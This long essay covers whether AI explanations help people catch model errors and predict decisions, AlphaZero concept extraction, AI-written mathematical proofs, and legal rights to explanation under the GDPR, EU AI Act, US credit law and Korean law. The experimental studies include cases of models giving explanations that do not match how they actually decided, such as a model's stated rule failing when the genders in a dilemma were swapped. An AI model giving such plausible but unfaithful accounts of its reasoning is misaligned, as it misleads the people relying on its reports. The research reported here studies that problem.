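Even a true account of a refusal doesn't help people who can't use it. The bank employee who reviews Steve's complaint needs to be able to use it to notice when the model is wrong, and Steve needs to be able to use it to predict what the model would do if he changed something in his application. Researchers have tested both abilities, though mostly with exam questions and trivia rather than loans.

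### Catching a model's errors

In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies in advance and made half of them wrong. Each reply included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| Theta's reply | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
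|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers was high in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. An explanation raised agreement whether or not the answer was right. It also made people more confident and less curious. When Theta was right, 71.4% wanted to ask a follow-up question after a bare answer, but only 28.2% did after an explanation. Sources were more useful, because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

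Most people got this benefit without reading much, since 189 of the 308 never clicked a link. On questions that Theta got wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time when they clicked a link, compared with 24.2% when they had links but didn't click. This difference may be because careful people clicked more often.

Some explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. When asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself like this, and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. A model that writes more consistent explanations might therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

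Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used harder questions. They asked 125 people who had finished high school to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Again, half the answers were wrong, so someone who trusted every answer would not look like a good judge, as they would with a nearly perfect model.

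Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answers. The others also saw either the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments made people accept answers regardless of whether they were correct. Their figures support this for the one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong ones from 54.2% to 58.0%. But the chain of thought helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, since it raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54.0%.

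People who saw arguments for and against accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, the lowest share of any group. That is promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference from the group that saw only the answers is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

The participants also rated whether each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers. The participants were confusing plausibility with faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg had warned.

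Explanations helped in one recent study. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten LSAT logic questions each, with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Students who saw only the answers got 48.5% of the questions right. Those who also saw the model's explanations got 72.5%, more than the model's own 60%. They accepted more of its right answers and replaced 47.5% of its wrong answers with the correct one, compared with 27.5% in the group without explanations. Each group had only 20 students, but the difference in accuracy was statistically significant.

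The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a grid. They showed 27 students each puzzle, then the model's answer, then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the students saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written problem, though they can't be sure, because the two tasks also used different models. Another possible reason is that a logic question contains everything needed to settle it, so a student can check each sentence of the explanation against the question and find the one that doesn't follow. A fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* fits this idea. Participants could open two passages of evidence for each claim, and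 64% opened both every time. Explanations did not make participants rely on the model too much, and some participants used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

If this is right, an explanation helps people catch errors when they have something to check it against. If a letter gives the figure for Steve's debt, he can check it against his bank statements, and the employee who reviews his complaint can check it against his file. If the letter says only that his debt "contributed significantly" to the result, neither has anything to check that against.

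### Predicting the next decision

These studies tested whether people could tell a right answer from a wrong one. An explanation can help with that and still misreport how the model got its answer. A simulation test comes closer to the question of real reasons. It assumes that a person who has understood why a model made one decision should be better at predicting its next one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a version with two rounds of prediction:

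1. Show the person a case, the model's decision and a changed version of the case.
2. Ask what the model will decide in the changed version.
3. Show the explanation of the original decision and ask again.
4. Run the model on the changed version and mark both predictions.

Only the improvement from the first prediction to the second counts, because people can guess many decisions without any explanation. If Steve took this test, a letter saying that neither his income nor his debts alone would have led to a refusal should let him predict that he'd get the loan if he cleared his debts.

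*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* expresses the improvement as a share of what was possible:

gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Here A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation, and A₁ is the accuracy with it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, it removes a fifth of the errors, so the gain is 20%.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-ups to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy improved by up to six points for some kinds of follow-up question and fell by two points for another.

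The participants' comments help explain the small gain. They did well when the explanation stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. They had trouble when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't discussed, and vivid details sometimes misled them. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

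Language models seem to benefit more than people do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, five language models made the predictions, using 7,000 pairs of cases drawn mostly from medical, employment and financial records. The explanations came from 18 models and produced gains of 11 to 37%. But between 5 and 15% of each model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers on each side were equal. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

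The gains also depended only partly on self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other families. A model's explanation of its own answer therefore contained something that another model's didn't, but most of the benefit came from what any capable model would say about such a case. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people's explanations of their own choices were mostly what an outsider would say.

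The gain can disappear on other tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two models' explanations of their behaviour on a different set of cases, with five language models as predictors, and found no improvement in their predictions. Researchers then trained the two models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour were often wrong.

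Longer explanations may not help either. Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors, and the models did slightly better with short explanations written after the answer than with step-by-step reasoning. Readers of a long chain of thought may also not be able to tell which steps mattered.

Steve's bank could run a simulation test on its letters without first working out what goes on inside the model. It could show 200 customers an applicant's refusal letter, ask what the model would decide if he cleared his debts, and compare their predictions with those of customers told only that he was refused. If the letter didn't improve predictions, it would be a poor guide to action, even if every sentence in it was true. If it did, the bank still wouldn't know whether the letter gave the real reasons, because a letter that cites a factor merely correlated with the real one can also support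 good predictions until someone changes that factor alone.

### Teaching grandmasters a new idea

All of these explanations used ideas their readers already had, such as debt or danger. A model that does something better than any person may have reasons that nobody has thought of. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract such reasons from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and to teach them to some of the world's best players.

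AlphaZero chooses its moves in two ways at once. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program explores how the game might continue after each move. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that would explain why AlphaZero preferred one continuation to another:

1. They collected positions that were likely to involve advanced ideas. To do this, they took two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, and kept positions in which the two disagreed about the best move.
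2. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with poorer ones that it had considered.
3. They looked for a pattern in the network's activity that was stronger throughout the chosen continuation than in the rejected ones. (For plans that avoid something, they looked for one that was weaker.)

To find this pattern, they solved

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

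where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activity at step t of the chosen and rejected continuations. The list of numbers v represents the concept, and v · z measures how strongly a position shows it. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in v, makes most of them zero, which removes irrelevant detail.

This produced many candidate concepts, including ideas that people already knew and patterns that fitted only one position. The researchers therefore applied two filters, the first of which tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in less than a fifth of the positions that best illustrated a concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. Students trained this way improved faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.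 This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games between strong human players, then tried to rebuild each concept from the patterns of activity each set produced. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

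In one surviving example, AlphaZero moves its queen back to its own first row and regroups its pieces on the queen's side. Most players would instead keep attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook, but according to Schut and colleagues, only AlphaZero's plan keeps its advantage.

Researchers turned the surviving concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters. The players first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and finally tried to apply what they had learned. All four improved at finding AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

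This was a kind of simulation test, because the players had to predict what AlphaZero would do in positions they hadn't seen it play. It provides some evidence that people can learn a reason that only a machine had. But four players are too few to estimate how much other grandmasters would learn, let alone ordinary players. It is also hard to separate learning one concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The student networks had a comparison group trained on random positions for this purpose, and a larger study could include a similar group of human players.

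Many of the candidates weren't new or general ideas in the first place, so the 97.6% doesn't mean that almost all of AlphaZero's reasons are impossible to teach. Also, a pattern that separates good continuations from poor ones may not be what made AlphaZero choose between them. When the researchers strengthened the network's patterns for concepts that people already knew, AlphaZero's moves followed those concepts more closely. That supports the method, but showing that AlphaZero uses each new concept would require the same test on that concept.

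Steve couldn't learn his bank's reasons this way. He would need to study many other people's applications and have something like a grandmaster's ability to generalise from them. A grandmaster can also test an idea by playing it out on the board. Even if Steve learned to recognise the applications that the model refuses, he wouldn't know whether those applicants would have failed to repay.

### New words for a machine's concepts

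The grandmasters learned from examples because the concepts had no names. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that sharing a machine's knowledge may require new language, and say they avoided the problem by relying on their players' skill. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently, so explaining a model in existing words will often misdescribe it. They propose that researchers coin words both for human concepts that a machine should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn.

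They say a useful word has to be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to carry precise information. They tested two new words, one that let them control the length of a language model's answers and one that made its answers more varied. These tests show that a model can learn a new word. But people already understand length and variety, so the tests don't show that a person can learn a machine's concept from a new word, which is what Steve would need.

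The previous section described a mixture of village names, old-fashioned spelling and round numbers that pushed a model towards refusal. No existing word covers this mixture, but the bank could call it "grendel" and publish fifty applications that had it and fifty that didn't. After studying them, Steve might learn to tell whether his own application was grendel. He could then understand a letter that gave this as the reason for his refusal, and predict what would happen if he rewrote the application.

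But he would also want to know why grendel applicants should not get loans. A new word can make a true explanation understandable without making the decision more reasonable. It may even make an arbitrary pattern sound like a technical standard, unless the bank publishes evidence that grendel applicants default more often. The word would still be better than an invented reason such as "insufficient financial stability", because critics could ask the bank for evidence about grendel applicants specifically.

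### Proofs that nobody understands yet

In mathematics, how a machine found its reasons matters much less. A proof gives anyone who follows it a normative reason to believe the theorem, and that reason is just as good if the proof was found by luck or by a process nobody can describe. For example, the schoolbook method that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave for 36 + 59 proves the answer, although the model hadn't used it.

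On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI released shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the groups. The missing reasoning matters little for a proof, because a mathematician can judge the argument without knowing what the model tried first.

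For many of the results, OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean rejects a proof unless every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules, so a mistake in the argument is very unlikely. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

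Errors are more likely to survive where there is no formal version. A company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Within a day, the company withdrew three papers because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also corrected 14 others. In one respect, this is how reasons ought to work, because the conclusions that depended on a false step fell once someone found it. The refusal in Steve's letter, by contrast, may stand even if the letter contains a false statement.

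A proof can pass every check and still leave its readers without an understanding of why the result is true. For example, the first n odd numbers always add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove this, one can show that it holds for the first odd number, and that adding the next one to n² gives n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)². A reader could accept every step and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. Drawing the numbers as dots shows the connection, because each odd number forms an L-shaped border that turns one square into the next larger one. Someone who has grasped this can work out 7 + 9 + 11 without adding, by removing a square of 9 dots from the corner of a square of 36.

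Understanding a proof in this sense resembles passing a simulation test or learning from AlphaZero, because the reader can apply the idea to a problem the proof didn't cover. Lean doesn't test whether a reader can do this. Some of OpenAI's papers seem to do badly by this standard. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

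One reader's reaction to one paper can't represent all 722 papers, and other mathematicians were impressed. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that a person who proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. But people had edited that paper to make it easier to read, according to The Free Press Journal.

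Much of the criticism is also about understanding. Before the release, more than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Afterwards, the Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called for a return to a science centred on human understanding. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the association's statement. OpenAI seems to accept part of the complaint, since it has promised to explain results more clearly in future papers and to fund workshops on understanding them.

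The workshops may well succeed. Mathematicians often simplify a difficult proof over the years, and they can do the same with a machine's proof because the whole argument is on the page. So an unintelligible proof is a reason people haven't learned yet, but a false account of Steve's refusal would still be false no matter how clearly someone rewrote it.

Some official decisions can be checked almost like a mathematical proof. If the rules bar any family with assets above $100,000, and a family has $120,000, the refusal follows in one step. The family can check that step without knowing how a language model arrived at it, and can refute it by showing that the figure is wrong. The decision to refuse Steve can't be proved this way, because high debts make default more likely but not certain, and someone has to decide how much risk is too much. The family might still care what prompted its refusal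 if it suspected that the office applied the rule to only some applicants.

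## Does the law demand the actual reasons?

In the European Union, Steve's bank isn't free to decide how much to tell him. If a computer alone refused his loan, two provisions of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply. Article 22 bars decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal effects on a person or affect him about as seriously. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must let Steve have a person intervene, give his view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles him to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

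That phrase could mean anything from a one-sentence explanation to the full formula. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted it on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a refused mobile phone contract.

### A phone contract at €10 a month

An Austrian phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her credit standing too low.

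When CK asked how the agency had assessed her, it gave her a score that showed very good credit standing and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The Vienna court that later heard her case saw clear signs that this information was false, because the profile behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. If so, the agency had explained a score that played no part in the decision.

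Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself. The agency appealed, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

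1. The personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex.
2. The formula that produced the score.
3. The value that CK received for each factor.
4. The intervals within which different data receive the same value.

This would have given CK something like SCHUFA's points table. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether the explanation was accurate. The Vienna court feared that without a check like this, an agency could say whatever it liked and the right to information would be worthless. In 2022 it asked the CJEU how much the right covered.

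### "The procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU first compared translations of the regulation. Where the English text has "meaningful", other versions have words for "useful", "relevant" or "significant", and the judges decided the information should be all of these. For "logic", the Czech version has a word for "procedure" and the Polish one a word for "principles". The judges then considered the information's purpose. People can't effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons that led to it, so the judges held that Article 15(1)(h) gives them a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

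The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" matters most for a proxy explanation, because a company can't meet this duty by describing a simpler calculation than the one it used. If the agency reached one result for the phone company and told CK about another, it has to explain the difference. The CJEU left the Vienna court to determine the facts.

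A company can't meet the duty by handing over the algorithm either, because the judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Steve's bank therefore couldn't just send him all 1,650 decision trees. The judges also held that complexity doesn't relieve a company of the duty to explain, so the bank couldn't refuse to explain because the trees were too complicated.

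That leaves a middle course, in which CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also understand how the agency used them, but the press release isn't binding. Under the judgment, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to explain CK's credit profile by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is counterfactual information of the kind Wachter and colleagues had proposed. The judges wrote only "could", so they didn't require counterfactuals or promise that one would always be enough.

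The judgment is less helpful on how CK could tell whether an explanation is true. It doesn't adopt the expert's list or give her a way to test the agency's account for herself. Another part of Article 15 lets her check the personal data behind the decision. That check would reveal a wrong date of birth, but not a false account of how the agency used a correct one.

If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had allowed companies to refuse access as a rule when a trade secret was at stake, but the CJEU held that EU law rules this out. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, calls this a first step, because consumers still have no direct right to learn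 how agencies weight their data. But the authority or court does receive the real calculation and could compare it with the explanation.

### What Austria did with the judgment

Twelve days later, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies, warning that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that the explanation had to concern the individual's own case, and that agencies could face fines. In May, the Federal Administrative Court held that another agency had not adequately explained its purposes and logic. The complaint dated from December 2018, more than six years earlier, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*.

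The most detailed application came in September 2025, in the Datenschutzbehörde's *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025). A man had applied online for electricity and gas through a service company. Within one minute, the supplier sent one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. It had looked up his "RiskIndicator", a score calculated by the credit agency KSV1870.

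The supplier told him to take any questions to KSV1870, which replied that it only passed on information and that the supplier alone had decided. The CJEU had already ruled in a 2023 case about SCHUFA that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The Datenschutzbehörde therefore found that both companies had made automated decisions and owed him an explanation.

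KSV1870 had sent the man a list of variables and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority held that this explained nothing, because no other effect is possible. KSV1870 had also told him that payment problems count against people and that property counts in their favour, both of which are obvious. He still couldn't judge whether his data were right, challenge the result or see how much different data would have changed it.

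The authority gave both companies four weeks to send an explanation that met these requirements:

- It shows which of his data went into the score and by what mathematical and statistical principles.
- It makes clear how important each input was and how it influenced the result.
- It describes how the score could affect a contract.
- An average person can understand it and get it easily.

The supplier received up to 10,000 applications a month and could rely on the contract exception, but KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no consent from him and no law authorising its scoring. The authority forbade KSV1870 to calculate such scores about him for automated decisions unless he consented. Both companies could appeal.

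The case also shows why an explanation has to come quickly. After the man complained, KSV1870 reviewed his score by hand and improved it, and the supplier offered him a different tariff. By then he had signed a more expensive contract with a competitor.

Other rulings have narrowed the right. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), heard a case in June about a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. The lower court found that the company could automatically refuse to let customers pay by invoice or in instalments if their scores were bad, and thought this possibility was enough to give him a right to an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the ruling aside, holding that the right depends on an actual automated decision that affected the person, and that the lower court hadn't established that there was one.

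This follows from the text of the regulation, but it creates a problem for some people. A shopper who isn't offered payment by invoice may not know whether a score was the cause. He would have to learn that from the shop before he could ask the agency how it calculated the score.

In another case, a man argued that the statistical criteria behind his score were his personal data, because the agency had linked them to him through his age and address. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that the court rejected this argument. Steve could therefore demand to see the address an agency holds for him, but perhaps not the default rate it assigns to people who live there. He might still learn that rate through the separate duty to explain the logic. In the same case, the Datenschutzbehörde had found that the agency breached that duty.

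A late explanation doesn't automatically end a dispute. In the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025), a company claimed it had since supplied the missing information. The judges still took up the case because the appealing authority maintained that the new information was also incomplete. By December 2025, the CJEU had received another set of questions about automated credit scoring, according to *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025).

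### Would a list of SHAP values be enough?

Suppose Steve's bank answers his request with a SHAP list. The CJEU's judgment doesn't mention SHAP or any other explanation method, so a court would have to check the list against the general requirements.

The bare list would probably fail, because an average applicant can't interpret +0.135 and the numbers don't describe the procedure. The bank could add that a model trained on past loans had estimated Steve's risk of default, that the list compares him with an average applicant, and that his debts counted most. The fuller explanation would be much easier to defend, because it concerns Steve's own case and shows how important each input was, as the Datenschutzbehörde had told KSV1870 to do.

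He still couldn't tell what would have changed the result. Two models can give him identical SHAP values even if paying off his debts would get him the loan under only one of them. The Datenschutzbehörde objected to KSV1870's explanation partly because it didn't show the man how far different data would have led to another result. The bank would need to add a counterfactual that it had checked by rerunning his application.

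The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy. SHAP averages the results of running the model on many altered applications, which isn't how the model scored Steve. A strict judge might conclude that the bank had described a different procedure from the one it used. But the CJEU can't have meant that an explanation must reproduce the calculation, because it rejected step-by-step descriptions as unintelligible. It also suggested giving information about how results vary, which doesn't reproduce the calculation either.

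On the most plausible reading, an explanation may simplify the procedure but not misstate it. A plain description of the model, a SHAP list in words and a checked counterfactual would together have a fair chance of meeting that standard. Even a clear surrogate would not if it named the wrong factors. Steve could rarely tell whether an explanation was accurate, so a lot would depend on whether the Datenschutzbehörde or its counterpart in his country asked the bank for evidence that the explanation matched the model.

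### Article 86 of the AI Act

Steve's right under the GDPR depends on the decision being automated. If a loan officer reads the model's score, looks through Steve's file and makes up her own mind, Article 22 doesn't apply, and neither does the CJEU's ruling. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for cases like this. It covers decisions an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person has the final say. These are the systems listed in Annex III, except those that run critical infrastructure. They include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide whether they qualify for public benefits or screen job applicants.

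The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, which here is the bank. The company that built the model has no duty to Steve under this article. The bank has to explain the decision only if it has legal effects on him or affects him similarly, and if he considers that it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. He is then entitled to clear and meaningful explanations of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure and the main ...".

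Imagine the bank writes, "Our loan officer considered a credit score from an AI system, your income and the length of your employment. The score was below our usual minimum, and she saw no reason to make an exception." This describes the system's role. If "the decision" means the officer's decision, it also gives the main elements of that decision. But it doesn't tell Steve why the model gave him that score. The article mentions the system's role and the elements of the decision, but doesn't expressly cover the reasons for the system's output.

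A court could read Article 86 more generously. The preamble says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and Steve can't do much if he is told only that his score was low. If the officer follows the score in nearly every case, whatever lowered it is arguably a main element of the decision. She might then also be drawing strongly on the score in the CJEU's sense, so the GDPR would apply after all. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

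If the computer makes the decision, the bank has to explain the procedure actually applied to Steve's data. Somewhat oddly, if the bank adds an officer who exercises real judgement, it may, on the narrow reading, only have to tell him what the computer was for. Steve gains an officer who can change the decision, but she may know no more than he does about where the score came from.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act set a general starting date of 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted this year, known as the Omnibus, postponed the rules for the high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a later chapter than those rules, on enforcement and remedies. If the postponement covers only the high-risk chapter, Steve has formally had this right since August. But the article that classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed chapter,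 so the bank could argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to apply to until December 2027. Steve could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Annex III list, which already exists. The bank's argument fits the purpose of the delay better, so the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim until then.

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. That would help lenders and suppliers that handle applications in bulk. The proposal would also let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. It doesn't change Article 15(1)(h), so the duty to explain would survive.

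### Specific reasons in the United States

American credit law is older and in one respect stricter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant to specific reasons when a lender refuses credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the "principal" reasons. The lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

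The official commentary on the regulation comes close to requiring motivating reasons. The stated reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the actual reason, rather than one that sounds more sensible, even if the applicant can't see what the actual reason has to do with creditworthiness. The commentary gives the age of a car as an example.

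The commentary describes how to find the principal reasons in a points system. The lender calculates the average points for each factor among applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, then names the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. Suppose Steve gets 10 points for his debts, 30 for his income and none for his time at his address, while the averages are 60, 55 and 15. He is 50 points short on debts, 25 on income and 15 on address, so the lender names them in that order.

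For a score that only adds up points, Shapley values give exactly these three numbers if the reference is the same group of applicants. Lenders with complex models can therefore present SHAP as a natural extension of a method that regulators already accept. But a complex model has no fixed number of points for each factor. On Pratama and Tseng's data, SHAP and LIME ranked the factors differently, so the principal reasons a lender sends an applicant could depend on which method it uses. The commentary allows other methods only if they produce substantially similar results.

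In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that a lender can't excuse vague or missing reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. It noted that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't simply tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of her shopping habits, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

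These circulars only state how the bureau interprets the law. It can withdraw them without changing the law, and it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The Act and Regulation B require specific and accurate reasons with or without the circulars, so a lender with an opaque model has the same legal problem.

A notice can meet these requirements and still leave Steve with little to act on. The commentary doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against him, so "length of residence" is enough. It also advises against giving more than four reasons. The two models with identical SHAP values would produce the same notice. It would name his income and debts, but he wouldn't know whether clearing the debts would help. The Act also doesn't require the lender to reconsider. If the mistake is in a credit agency's report, he can dispute it with the agency under a separate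 law and then apply again.

### South Korea's exception for the unexplainable

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, classifies loan screening as a "high-impact" use of AI. Under the act, people affected by an AI system should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind its final result. Companies that supply or use high-impact systems must also have a plan for explaining results and the criteria behind them.

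The Korean requirement sounds much like the CJEU's "procedure and principles", and it comes closer than Article 86 to requiring the model's actual reasons. But people are entitled to an explanation only as far as it is technically and reasonably possible. A Korean lender with a deep neural network can therefore argue that a vague explanation is the best one available. The CJEU and the American bureau both rejected that argument, which gives a lender that can't explain its model a reason to choose another one. The Korean exception weakens that incentive, although a court could decide that an explanation was reasonably possible because the lender could have used a simpler model.

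### The older duty of public bodies

Courts worked out what counts as an honest statement of reasons, mostly in disputes with public authorities, long before anyone used computers to make decisions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's own administration to give reasons for its decisions. English law has no such general duty, but statutes and judges impose one in many situations. In a 2004 planning case, the House of Lords held that reasons can be short as long as a reader can understand why the authority decided as it did and what it concluded on the main disputed issues.

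An authority must also keep to the reasons it gave. Westminster City Council refused to house a homeless man and gave one reason in its letter. When he went to court, the official responsible offered a different one. In 1995, the Court of Appeal wouldn't let the council defend the decision on the new ground, because later evidence may clarify the original reasons but not replace them. The US Supreme Court had laid down a similar rule in *Chenery* (1943). Under that rule, judges can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency relied on when making it.

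Both rules are a problem for a benefits office that lets a model refuse an applicant and looks for reasons only when he sues. They are less of an obstacle to an office that attaches a generated explanation to every refusal, because that explanation exists from the start and the official who signs the letter adopts it. The explanation may still have nothing to do with how the model reached its decision.

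The US Supreme Court dealt with a false reason of this kind in 2019, in a case that didn't involve AI. The commerce secretary wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census and said the answers would help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had first set out to add the question and then looked for another department to request it. The majority concluded that the stated reason seemed contrived and sent the decision back. Like the finance minister who taxed sugary drinks, the secretary had offered a normative reason that wasn't his motivating one. The majority refused to accept it, even though the question might have been lawful if the reason had been genuine.

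| Rule | Decisions it covers | What must be true of the explanation | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with serious effects | It describes the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The formula and the individual steps |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on output from a listed high-risk system | It gives the system's role and the main elements of the decision | On a narrow reading, why the system gave that output |
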